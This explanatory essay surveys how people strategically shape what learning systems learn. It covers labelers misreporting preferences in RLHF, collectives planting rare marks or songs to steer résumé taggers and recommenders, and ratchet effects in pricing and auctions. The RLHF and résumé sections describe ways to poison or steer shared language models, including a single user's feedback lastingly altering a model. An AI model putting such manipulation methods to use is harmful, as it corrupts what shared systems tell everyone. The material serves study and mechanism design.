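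Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay's problem wouldn't have occurred if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous tweets, because people face consequences for posting profanity at work. That would probably have deterred the pranksters, but through a different mechanism from the collegial one. In the newsletter case, the colleague is worse off when drafts differ from what she wants. At work, people can suffer for saying something unpopular, even if they mean it. An assistant that learned from work accounts would get politer demonstrations, but not necessarily more honest ones.

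Both papers consist of proofs and simulations, so they don't show how large a loss real people would accept to steer a shared assistant. Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money to train an AI, but only tiny amounts.

### Labelers who train a language model

Labelers are an extreme case because their only direct benefit from choosing a label is their pay. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones the labelers preferred. A labeler who wants the finished model to share their views loses nothing by misreporting which answer they prefer.

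Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately and then look for the best compromise. Such a method is strategyproof if honest labeling is every labeler's best plan whatever the others do. In their simplest example, with feature names added here for clarity, one labeler cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth 0.5 and B still 0.75. The model then learns to give B, which the dishonest labeler values at 0.75, compared with 0.5 for A.

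The researchers also prove that one dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their worst case, everyone but one labeler mildly prefers answer A, and their preferences add up to the strongest preference a single labeler can report. Answer B is rich in a feature that nobody cares about. The remaining labeler, who very slightly prefers B, claims to care about that feature as strongly as possible, which narrowly outweighs everyone else's preferences. The model then gives answer B, which is worth almost nothing to anyone.

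This is a mathematical construction, not an experiment with a language model. It depends on the honest majority having only weak preferences, since a single liar could not outweigh many labelers with strong ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) experimented on small open models and found that one ordinary user's feedback could lastingly change what a shared model tells everyone. However, that user supplied a far larger share of the feedback than one person would on a large service.

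Preventing such manipulation altogether can also leave the group with a much worse answer. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice, worth 0.99. The shared choice is worth 9.9 in total, compared with about 1 for any favorite. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method has to follow a single labeler, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among such procedures, so it can't reliably find the shared choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case.

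### Medians, lotteries and checks against the facts

To escape this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the model can vary each feature of its answers independently, for example becoming warmer without becoming longer. Their method then uses the median of the labelers' preferences for each feature instead of the average. If a third colleague joined the newsletter and showed 0.5, the median of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 would be 0.5. The formal colleague couldn't raise the median by showing 1.2 or even 12.

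The method estimates preferences from noisy comparisons, so labelers still have a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each one compares more pairs. The researchers also claim that the model approaches the best possible compromise as the number of labelers grows. This requires the median to be close to the average, which isn't true when tastes are lopsided. If 90% of people dislike a feature slightly (−0.05) and 10% love it (+1), the average is positive and the median is negative, however many labelers take part. Using the median discourages exaggeration, but it also gives no extra weight to people who really do care more.

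Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic. In their model, each query offers a choice between two answers, and a person's welfare is a weighted sum of features added up over all queries. Settling each query by a vote is then strategyproof, as long as more support for an answer never makes it less likely. This is consistent with Gibbard's result, which allows honest voting between two options. Another strategyproof rule is to pick a random person for each query and answer as that person would. They prove that one fixed model can reproduce the average effects of this lottery, either exactly or as closely as desired, because the model's own randomness can replace the random choice of person.

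They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, already behaves like this lottery when the training queries resemble those the model later faces. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, it is also strategyproof. But the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooled training gives labelers reasons to lie, because it amounts to a Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

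For example, suppose three labelers rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the first three falsely rank C above B, then B falls to 4 points, C rises to 5 and A wins.

The two findings seem to differ because of what happens after training. A model that gives each answer about as often as labelers preferred it behaves like a lottery, so a false label only lowers the chance of an answer the labeler likes. If a developer pushes the model toward whichever answer scores highest, small changes in the scores can decide the winner, and labelers have a reason to rank a strong rival to their favorite answer last. So the optimistic result applies less well the harder a developer optimizes the model.

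Lotteries also ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that badly harms the hundredth, a random-labeler rule gives that answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. They then used real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers to estimate the loss. It was limited in all four cases because the extreme pattern of the worst case didn't appear. These estimates treat the recorded choices as sincere, so they measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule, not how much people lie.

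Some of the 2,387 people who had judged language-model answers did worse than if the model had chosen at random. This was true under the lottery, ordinary RLHF and even the rule that maximizes total welfare. The researchers show how to guarantee everyone a minimum by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it, though this lowers the average somewhat. They don't claim that this rule is strategyproof, and people could gain extra weight by exaggerating how badly an answer would hurt them.

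Other work allows some manipulation but limits how much anyone can gain from it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a training method that represents groups in proportion to their size. Each group does best to report its top choice truthfully, and its gain from any other kind of misreporting is limited.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, encourage honesty by checking people's answers. In their setting, workers judge which of two statements about something like traffic is right, and the platform later learns the truth, for example from road sensors. It then gives more weight to workers who were accurate, so a worker who exaggerates to gain influence risks losing it later. The researchers prove that honest reporting is each worker's best strategy. They also prove that a median would keep making avoidable errors,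 because it never gives full credit to the most accurate worker. But their method needs a fact to check against, and no measurement can show that a newsletter should have been written at 0.45.

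## Users who coordinate to change what a system learns

The newsletter colleague could shift a shared assistant toward her taste because she supplied half of its examples. On a platform with millions of users, one person's clicks are a negligible part of the data, so people who want to change what it shows everyone have to act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* gives examples from TikTok, where users have organized to boost Black creators and marginalized authors whose work they believed the algorithm was suppressing. In the paper's survey, 32 of 100 people said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence other users' feeds.

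### Why one user barely matters

One person can do little in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model of people who click less as their opinions drift. In the model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1. A reactive user starts with some probability of clicking and cuts that probability by a fixed factor each time their opinion is too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the platform's pull is strong enough, this user eventually stops clicking.

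Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of −1 and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. When a user clicks, their next opinion is 40% their original opinion, 10% the average of other users' opinions and 50% the recommendation. When they don't click, it is 80% their original opinion and 20% the average of the others'. Users who always click end up at about 0.11. If one user stops clicking while the others continue, that user ends up at about −0.78 rather than −1, because the others still influence them.

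This user mostly keeps their original view, but this barely affects the platform's payoff, which in the model is the average click rate. In one simulation, 99 users click on everything and the hundredth starts by clicking 90% of the time. The average is 99.9% if the hundredth user never changes, and would be 99% if that user never clicked.

A group that withheld its clicks would lower the platform's click rate only in proportion to the group's size, so ten users out of a hundred could reduce it by at most ten percentage points. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists data strikes, in which users jointly withhold their data, among the ways to put pressure on platforms. In a model like this one, a strike would need many participants to have a large effect. Groups that add carefully chosen data can have a large effect with far fewer.

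### Planting a signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, developed a theory of such groups. A fraction α of a platform's users agree to change their data in a particular way, and the firm trains its model on the mixture:

training data = α × (the group's changed data) + (1 − α) × (ordinary data)

For example, freelancers could add an unusual mark to their résumés so that the firm's model learns to associate the mark with the label "web developer." The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives this label to a randomly chosen résumé with the mark added. The critical mass is the smallest α that reaches a chosen level of success.

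Suppose members can change both their résumés and the labels attached to them. If the firm trains its model perfectly, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already have the mark. Δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly those résumés point to some other label. The group is competing only with other people who use the mark, so it can be tiny if the mark is rare. With Δ at its maximum of 1, the formula guarantees these success rates:

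| Group's share of users | Mark on 1 in 10,000 ordinary résumés | Mark on 1 in 100 ordinary résumés |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | no guarantee |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% |

Taken literally, the formula implies that one person can succeed with a mark that nobody else uses. In practice, a model may not learn a pattern from a single example, so the full formula subtracts a penalty for imperfect training. Hardt and colleagues corrected this penalty in a 2024 revision.

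"Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning" tests its theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tags each one with up to ten IT skills. Members of the collective marked their résumés by inserting a rare dash symbol after every 20th word. When members could change both the text and the labels, altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés was enough to control the model's output consistently.

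Freelancers may not be able to choose their own labels, however, so in a second version of the experiment, only people who already had the target label added the mark. About a tenth of them (275 to 1,250 résumés, depending on the skill) had to take part for the model to reliably include the skill in its list. Even then, the model did not reliably rank the skill first, probably because other words in the résumés were stronger evidence. When the researchers randomized some of the labels to weaken that evidence, the group gained much more control over which skill ranked first.

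Longer training also made the model easier to steer, presumably because it learned rare patterns better. A firm can't protect itself just by training its model more thoroughly.

### Where to put a song in a playlist

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applies the idea to music. In its scenario, fans of a little-known artist each add one new song to a playlist they own, hoping that a streaming service will recommend it to other people. Unlike the viewer who skips a cat video, the fans give up almost nothing, because each playlist changes by only one song.

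The researchers simulated this offline with a model that Deezer had used to suggest songs for continuing a playlist. They trained it on playlists that US Spotify users created between 2010 and 2017, gave it the beginnings of 10,000 other playlists, and counted how often it recommended the new song. They define amplification as the share of these test playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means the song gets recommendations in proportion to its presence in the data.

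| Playlists changed | Same early position in every playlist | Random position | Right after the playlist's least popular song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.02 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 2,000 | 0 to 0.07 | 4.3 | 10.7 |

The last strategy works because the model learns which songs tend to follow which. If fans place their song after a hit, it competes with the many songs that follow that hit in other people's playlists. But nearly half the songs in the data appear only once, and if fans place their song after one of these, that single insertion may be the strongest evidence the model has of what comes next.

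Amplification peaked at about 25, with 60 playlists according to one part of the paper and about 250 according to another. At that peak, the song received roughly 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances. Still, with 200 playlists, the model recommended the song for only about 0.5% of the test playlists.

Larger groups did better by placing the song just before the most popular songs in their own playlists. When a group controlled 2% of all playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10, compared with 1.8 for ordinary songs that appear equally often.

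To find the least popular songs, fans need to know how often each song appears in the platform's data, which they usually can't see. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner instead used public Spotify stream counts they collected in 2024. A group with 1% of the playlists still had over 85% of the effect it would have had with perfect information.

Other artists lost little, and the losses did not fall on any particular competitor. But the simulated members were a random sample of users, while real fans of one artist probably have similar playlists. The platform also did not try to defend itself. The same strategy would work for a star or for one person who controls many playlists.

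*CoSimRec* (2026) tests how far these results extend by simulating coordinated activity in several recommenders. It finds that the effect of coordination depends on both the data and the recommender. In tests with LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of users and the items they choose, coordinated accounts had to connect their target to the rest of the network, and even that was not always enough. The paper also distinguishes exposure from persuasion, since people may see promoted content without changing their minds.

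Groups can also interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims align. In the résumé example, if two groups of freelancers attached different labels to the same rare mark, a perfectly trained model would learn the larger group's label.

### Rating a book for someone else's benefit

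The playlist fans want more listeners for an artist they like, while the users in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* help other people get better recommendations by engaging with content they don't enjoy.

The paper starts with a common type of recommender that treats its data as a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell records how much the user engages with the item, but most cells are empty because nobody can try everything. The recommender fills them in by assuming that a few patterns of taste explain the whole table, a method called matrix completion. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. In the paper's simplified model, the recommender keeps only patterns above a certain strength because it can't explore every taste.

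Suppose 100 mainstream readers are split evenly among four bestsellers, and four other readers like only one niche book. Everyone rates their favorite 1 and everything else 0. When n readers share a favorite, the strength of that pattern is √n, so each bestseller has a strength of 5 and the niche book has a strength of 2. If the recommender discards patterns weaker than 3, it discards the niche one. The mainstream readers get their favorites, and the niche readers get a bestseller they rate 0.

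Everyone in this example rated honestly. The paper proves that the same thing happens whenever the two groups like entirely different items and the limit falls between the strengths of their patterns.

Now suppose that eight mainstream readers, two fans of each bestseller, rate the niche book 0.9 although they have no interest in it. The strength of its pattern rises to about 3.1, so the recommender keeps it, and all 104 readers get their favorite book. Four mainstream readers would not be enough, because they would raise the strength only to about 2.7. The rating also has to stay below 1, because if the eight readers rated the niche book 1.1, the recommender would start giving it to them.

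The paper calls such ratings uprating. It gives conditions under which uprating improves the target group's recommendations without making anyone else's worse. These conditions cover only "picky" users, who like a single item. Other minority readers still get books they don't want, so each neglected group would need its own campaign.

The paper's guarantee also doesn't cover helpers who all have the same favorite. Uprating can still work in that case, but it fails if too few or too many people take part. If all 100 mainstream readers loved the same bestseller, between 7 and 84 of them could help the niche readers by rating the niche book 0.9. With 85 or more, the recommender would treat the two books as parts of one shared taste and recommend the bestseller to the niche readers again.

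The researchers provide an algorithm that calculates an effective rating and tolerates some error in its inputs. But users could only estimate inputs such as the recommender's limit and the strength of the mainstream patterns.

### When the protest helps the platform

In this model, uprating also benefits the platform, though users may think of it as a protest. A platform that wants accurate recommendations gains because four more readers get a book they like. A platform that wants engagement gains because the eight helpers add 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 to the total of all ratings.

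The second result follows from how the model measures engagement, which gives insincere ratings the same weight as sincere ones. A real platform could lose if advertisers paid for attention that helpers only pretended to give, or if the platform used the same ratings for other decisions.

To test uprating in a more realistic setting, the researchers trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using data on 85,238 Goodreads users. Given four books, the model had to pick the two that the user had chosen. It got at least one right for 98.8% of test users but did badly for readers with unusual tastes when the other two books were popular.

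The researchers then chose ten neglected authors and altered the training data to simulate a campaign by 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. Each participant added one of the neglected authors' new books to their shelf and interacted with an older book by at least one of these authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended the ten authors' new books to between 7% and 58% of the test users who had actually chosen them. Afterward, it recommended them to at least 90%, and its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

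The improvement is large, but it rests on only 149 test cases across the ten authors, and some authors had just ten readers. The researchers expect that smaller groups would also succeed, but computing costs kept them from testing this. The accuracy figure may also miss some harm. Each test user chose from only four books, so most people who would dislike the promoted books were probably never offered them.

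### Free riders, wrong theories and bots

Even when a campaign would work, people may prefer to let others do it. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic model by the economist Mancur Olson. Joining costs a person c and brings them the benefit S(α), while someone who stays out gets a fraction γ of that benefit for free. Joining is worthwhile when

S(α) − c > γ × S(α), which means S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

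If the burden of joining, c, is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit that members get, joining is worthwhile only once the group's success exceeds 0.5. The first members lose by joining, so someone may have to pay or persuade them, but the group sustains itself once its success passes 0.5.

If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. The playlist campaign is probably close to this case, since a fan who does nothing still enjoys seeing the artist succeed. The campaign therefore depends on participation taking almost no effort or on people enjoying it for its own sake. The mainstream readers in the book example gain nothing themselves, so they have to care at least a little about the niche readers.

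A group also has to be right about how the system learns. Fans who want to promote a song might agree to put it at the top of every playlist. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's simulation, that achieved nothing, even with 2,000 playlists, while agreeing only on the song and placing it at random gave an amplification of 4.3. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies groups whose coordination is noisy, and cites a news story about Taylor Swift fans who shared tips on making the old version of her album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new one.

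Members of a larger group can pool their data to learn things no single user could see, such as which songs are rare or which marks nobody else uses. They could also test a theory on a few accounts before everyone acts on it.

Finally, a platform may find it hard to tell a campaign from a set of automated accounts, since both appear in the data as many accounts that suddenly favor the same item. Classic attacks on recommenders often use fake profiles, which a platform can look for. The fans Baumann and Mendler-Dünner describe are real people with ordinary playlists, so checking individual accounts would reveal little. The platform might detect the coordination from the song, which gets far more recommendations than other songs that appear equally often, but it still couldn't tell from this whether a fan club or one person with a thousand accounts was responsible.

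Removing suspicious data could hurt the people a campaign is meant to help, because a picky reader who interacts with only one niche book looks much like a bot created to promote it.

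## Holding back when the learner will use the knowledge against you

The readers who promoted a niche book and the fans who promoted a song wanted a system to learn something, but a shopper who would happily pay twice the asking price usually wants to hide this from the shop. The learner's interests conflict with the person's because anything it learns about how much the person can pay or produce lets it demand more next time. People naturally respond by buying less eagerly, or working less hard, than they would if nobody were learning. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and much of the early work on it concerned factories in planned economies.

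### The factory that hides its capacity

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, observed that economic planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance. A factory manager therefore has to weigh the reward for good output this year against a harder target next year. Weitzman assumed the planner follows a fixed rule for raising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought this unrealistic because planners rarely bind themselves to such a rule, and asked what happens when the planner is free to use whatever it has learned.

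In the main model, a factory is either strong or weak, and only its managers know which. Suppose the planner pays a bonus of 1 for each unit above a quota of 50. A weak factory does best by making 100 units at a cost of 50, which leaves it with no profit. A strong factory can make 100 units for 25 or 200 units for 100, and 200 is its best output for a single year. But once the planner knows that the factory is strong, the planner raises the quota to 100, which eliminates the factory's profit.

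| Strong factory's output this year | Profit this year | Profit next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The strong factory makes half of what it profitably could and passes for a weak one. The planner can discourage this by raising the first year's bonus, so that a factory gives up more by underproducing. By Freixas and colleagues' formulas, the bonus has to rise to about 1.41 before the strong factory prefers to reveal its strength. If 1 was the right bonus, both factories now produce too much, and the planner accepts this waste to get the information. Freixas and colleagues also find cases where the planner does better to offer terms so harsh that weak factories produce nothing in the first year, because a strong factory is less tempted to imitate a factory that earns nothing.

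### Why the learning is slow

With only two kinds of factory, a large enough bonus reveals which is which. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, showed that this stops working when ability can take any value in a range. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project cost, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its manager tried. They prove that no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is.

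This is because pretending to be slightly less able barely reduces a factory's payoff. In the factory example, suppose the strong factory imitates one that is 1% weaker, making 198 units instead of 200. It loses only 0.01 this year, since an extra unit adds little to its payoff when output is near 200. Next year the planner sets the quota for the weaker factory, and the strong one gains 1. Preventing this would take a bonus ten times as large, and the required bonus grows without limit as the gap between neighboring types shrinks.

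Laffont and Tirole find that a regulator who is only slightly unsure about a firm's ability should hardly try to learn it. Setting one cost target for nearly all firms is close to the best the regulator can do. Efficient firms then meet the target with little effort, and the least efficient ones work harder than is ideal. More complicated schemes might do slightly better, but they would require the regulator to know the situation very precisely.

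A regulator that could commit, meaning make a binding promise, would offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it had learned in the first. Freixas and colleagues point out that a regulator always does at least as well with commitment as without it, because it could promise to do what it would have done anyway. They suggest that regulators seldom commit because people may not believe the promise, a successor may not honor it, and it takes a lot of work to write a plan that covers everything the regulator might learn later.

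They also expected the effect to occur well beyond planned economies. A fast typist is given more typing, a regulator lowers the prices of an efficient utility, and a government that bargains repeatedly with the same partner tries not to look easy to please.

### Two purchases from a seller who remembers

Shoppers face the same problem when a seller remembers what they bought. Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 or 4, with equal probability, and can buy one unit in each of two periods. The good costs nothing to make, and neither the buyer nor the seller discounts the second period.

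Acquisti and Varian analyze the general form of this setup in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2001). If buyers don't consider how their purchases affect later prices, the seller charges 10 at first, then 10 again to those who bought and 4 to those who refused. A high-value buyer pays 20 in total and a low-value buyer pays 4, so the seller earns an average of 12 per buyer.

If buyers look ahead but the seller can commit to its prices, the seller can do no better than charge 10 twice and earn 10. Acquisti and Varian prove that a committed seller never gains by basing prices on past purchases in this setup. The best plan that uses past purchases sells two units to each high-value buyer and one to each low-value buyer, but buyers' looking ahead limits what the seller can charge. This plan earns 9 here, the average of the 10 from always charging 10 and the 8 from always charging 4,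 so it can't beat the better of the two.

Now suppose the seller can't commit to future prices and sets each price at the start of its period. If only high-value buyers accept the first price, anyone who accepts it reveals a value of 10 and will pay 10 next time. A high-value buyer who refuses looks like a low-value one, pays 4 next time and gains 6. Accepting a first price of p gains the buyer 10 − p, so a high-value buyer accepts only if p is 4 or less. At a price of 4, low-value buyers buy too, and the purchase reveals nothing. The seller then charges 10 in the second period, since half the buyers will pay it, and earns 4 + 5 = 9.

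| | First price | Second price | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic buyers | 10 | 10 after a purchase, 4 after a refusal | 12 | 0 |
| Strategic buyers, committed seller | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Strategic buyers, no commitment | 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

A seller that kept no records would also earn 10, so this seller loses 1 by keeping records without being able to make promises. Buyers gain 3, all of it going to those who value the good at 10. The seller lowers its first price because it expects high-value buyers to hold out otherwise, so no high-value buyer in the last row refuses an offer, and sales data from this market would show no sign of people holding back.

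The seller could also open at 10, but at most a third of high-value buyers would accept. If more did, the remaining refusals would come mostly from low-value buyers, so the seller would cut its second price to 4, and all the high-value buyers would prefer to refuse. Opening at 10 therefore earns only about 6.7. It becomes the better plan when more than 64% of buyers have the high value. With 80%, it earns about 14.7, compared with 12 from starting at 4 and 16 with commitment. Acquisti and Varian sketch this second kind of outcome, in which the seller charges the same prices as a committed seller but earns less because some high-value buyers hold out.

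### Behavior-based price discrimination

In behavior-based price discrimination, a seller sets prices based on each customer's past purchases. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) surveys the research and finds that the seller's commitment problem recurs throughout.

In one version of the two-period model, buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller that can't recognize customers charges 0.50 in both periods. If it can recognize them, and both sides value the second period 10% less than the first, it starts at about 0.33, then charges returning customers 0.59 and everyone else 0.30. Buyers with values between 0.33 and 0.59 hold back in the first period, even though the price is below their value, because waiting gets them an even lower price. The seller's total profit is about 10% lower than if it couldn't recognize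 anyone.

The seller does worse the longer the relationship lasts. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe a result by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole for buyers who stay for many periods. A buyer who values the good at 10 and accepts a price above 4 gains less than 6 once, and nothing after that. By refusing, the buyer can get the good for 4 in every later period and gain 6 each time. Refusing is better for any buyer who values the next period more than half as much as the present one. In a very long relationship, the seller therefore charges 4 throughout, though it would earn 25% more by committing to a price of 10. Klaus Schmidt later extended the result to more than two types of buyer, who can all build a reputation for having the lowest value.

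A long-term contract solves part of the problem because the buyer no longer has to fear a higher price after the first purchase. If buyers discount each period by 10%, a high-value buyer will accept a contract at 4.60 a period, because waiting for one at 4 would mean going without for a period. Hart and Tirole show that long-term contracts help the seller even when it can offer to renegotiate later.

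More data doesn't necessarily help the seller either. In a model by J. Miguel Villas-Boas, new buyers keep arriving, and the seller recognizes its past customers but can't tell new arrivals from people who declined to buy earlier. The seller then raises and lowers the price for people without a purchase record, cutting it after each high price to sell to the buyers who waited. If the seller could also see who was new, it would offer those who had waited an even lower price. More people would then wait, and the seller would earn less.

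### Why sellers track customers anyway

Acquisti and Varian ask why companies have spent so much on tracking if, as their own result suggests, strategic buyers make it unprofitable. They offer two main answers.

First, many buyers may be myopic. Suppose the seller in the earlier example charges 10 and then offers 4 to anyone who refused. Strategic buyers wait, and the seller earns 4 + 8m on average, where m is the myopic share of buyers. This is more than the 10 it would get from a fixed price only if m is above three quarters. Some myopic buyers may know they are being tracked but find it too much trouble to delete cookies or pay anonymously.

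The second answer is that the seller can use the same records to offer better service. Suppose half the buyers value a first purchase at 6 and the rest at 4. On the second purchase, stored payment details and good recommendations raise these values to 12 and 5. If the seller charges everyone 4 at first and returning customers 12, it earns an average of 10 per buyer, compared with 9 under the best plan that ignores purchase history. High-value buyers accept this because they gain 2 on the first purchase and lose nothing on the second. The service must be worth more to high-value buyers than to others, or the seller earns no more than it would with a fixed price. The plan also fails if high-value buyers can delete their cookies and return as new customers for 4, in which case the seller has to charge the high introductory price first.

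Competition can further weaken the case for tracking. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas point out that a firm may gain if it alone uses tracking to set prices, but the whole industry loses when every firm does, because firms use the information to lure away each other's customers. They also discuss work by Curtis Taylor and others in which a firm can benefit from protecting its customers' privacy, because customers who expect their data to lead to higher prices later are more careful about what they reveal.

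### When one score follows a person from shop to shop

In these models, a seller uses only its own records. By contrast, *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2020) models a consumer who deals with a series of firms, each of which sees a score built from noisy records of all the consumer's past purchases. A strategic consumer buys less to lower the score, which reduces the average price.

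Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, illustrates the mechanism with two firms. As a numerical example, suppose a consumer would normally buy 10 − p units at a price of p, and the first firm, which has no costs, charges 5 and sells 5 units. Then suppose each extra unit she buys from the first firm raises the second firm's price by 0.20. She expects to buy 5 units from the second firm, so each extra unit she buys from the first will cost her 1 later, and she buys only 9 − p units. The first firm's most profitable price falls to 4.50, and she buys 4.5 units.

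She buys one unit less than she would like at that price, but the price is lower, and she comes out about 2.1 ahead on the first deal. The second firm may still know enough about her to charge more. Which effect is larger depends on how much she buys. Bonatti and Cisternas find that consumers with a high average willingness to pay benefit from the tracking, even though they seem to have the most to hide, because they gain more from lower average prices than they lose when firms charge them extra.

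Bonatti and Cisternas also find that firms prefer a score that gives more weight to old purchases than the most accurate estimate would. Each firm then knows slightly less about consumers' current tastes, but consumers hold back less, so the firms gain on balance.

All of this assumes that consumers can see their scores. If only firms see them, consumers respond less to prices, average prices rise, and consumers can end up worse off than if they had never thought about tracking. Secrecy helps the firms here, whereas in the product search study described earlier, a platform could benefit when shoppers understood its algorithm.

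### Software that learns what to charge

A pricing algorithm has to find out what people will pay by trying prices, because it doesn't start with a list of possible buyers and their probabilities. Suppose a program looks for the highest price a buyer will accept between 0 and 16, starting at 8 and always moving to the middle of the remaining range. A myopic buyer with a value of 10 buys at 8, refuses 12, buys at 10, and soon pays close to 10 every time. A strategic buyer with the same value refuses 8, then 4, then 2. This buyer loses 2 + 6 + 8 = 16 in missed bargains, but every later price is below 2, so the next two purchases make up the loss.

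*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) asks whether a seller can avoid this trap. It measures a pricing algorithm by its regret, which is the revenue the seller would have collected from a truthful buyer minus what it actually collects. For a buyer who values the good at v in each of T rounds, this is

regret = T × v − total payments

An algorithm learns successfully if its regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. The paper proves that this is possible if the buyer values the present more than the far future, and impossible without some such impatience.

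A buyer's impatience helps the seller, who can delay the reward for refusing. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10, its price is 8, and one refusal lowers the price to 7 for good. Refusing costs the buyer 2. If the buyer discounts each round by 10% and the price falls in the next round, the cut is worth 9, so refusing pays. If the seller waits 16 rounds to lower the price, the cut is worth only about 1.85, so the buyer does better to buy. The delay slows the seller's learning but makes the buyer's choices honest. In the earlier cat-video example, delay deterred the viewer who discounted future rewards but not the one who cared only about the eventual feed.

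If neither the buyer nor the seller discounts future rounds, no delay is long enough. Any algorithm that learns to collect nearly 4 a round from a buyer with a value of 4 must sell in almost every round at an average price of 4 or less, because that buyer won't accept an overall loss. A buyer with a value of 10 can make exactly the same choices and gain about 6 a round. That leaves the seller at most about 4 of the 10 available, so its regret stays near 6 a round forever. The seller could charge 10 from the start, but it would then earn nothing from buyers with a value of 4. It therefore can't learn to collect nearly the full value from both types of buyer, even though, unlike the seller in the two-period example, it can commit to any algorithm.

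Later work extends the problem to auctions, which handle most online advertising spending. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) reviews how strategic bidders can manipulate sellers that learn. An important target is the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher, so bidding one's true value is best in a single auction. But if the seller uses earlier bids to set later reserve prices, an honest high bid can raise what the bidder pays later.

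Suppose an advertiser is often the only bidder, and an ad slot is worth 10 to her in half the rounds and 4 in the rest. If she bids her true value while the seller is collecting data, the seller learns that a reserve price of 10 would bring in 5 a round and a reserve of 4 only 4, so it chooses 10. She can prevent this by bidding 4 in slightly more than a fifth of her high-value rounds. Fewer than 40% of her bids are then 10, so the seller chooses a reserve of 4 instead, and she gains 3 a round from then on. When she has rivals, this has a downside, because she may lose the rounds where she underbids.

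*Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) gives strategies for bidding against sellers that first explore and then exploit what they found. Its simpler strategies can be adapted to bidders who know little about the auction, whereas the advertiser above had to know how the seller learns and roughly where the seller's decision would change.

The learner can also be the one exploited, as when advertisers leave bidding to software that learns from past rounds and an auctioneer adapts its rules to take advantage of it. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies one auctioneer that repeatedly sells an item to several such bidders, and aims to design bidding algorithms that hold up when the auctioneer acts strategically.

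### Do people really hold back?

In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval's *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011) studied workers who expect firms to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. When firms and workers were tied to each other, there were substantial ratchet effects, meaning that workers held back output. The effect nearly disappeared under competition, whether market conditions favored firms or workers. A plausible reason is that a firm that demands too much of its best workers or pays them too little can lose them to another firm, which limits how it can use what it learns about them even if it has promised nothing.

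People outside laboratories also expect good performance to be used against them. Laffont and Tirole quote the organizational researchers Katz and Kahn, who described factory workers who believed, with some reason, that management would cut piece rates for anyone who earned much more than the standard. But these beliefs don't show how much output the workers withheld.

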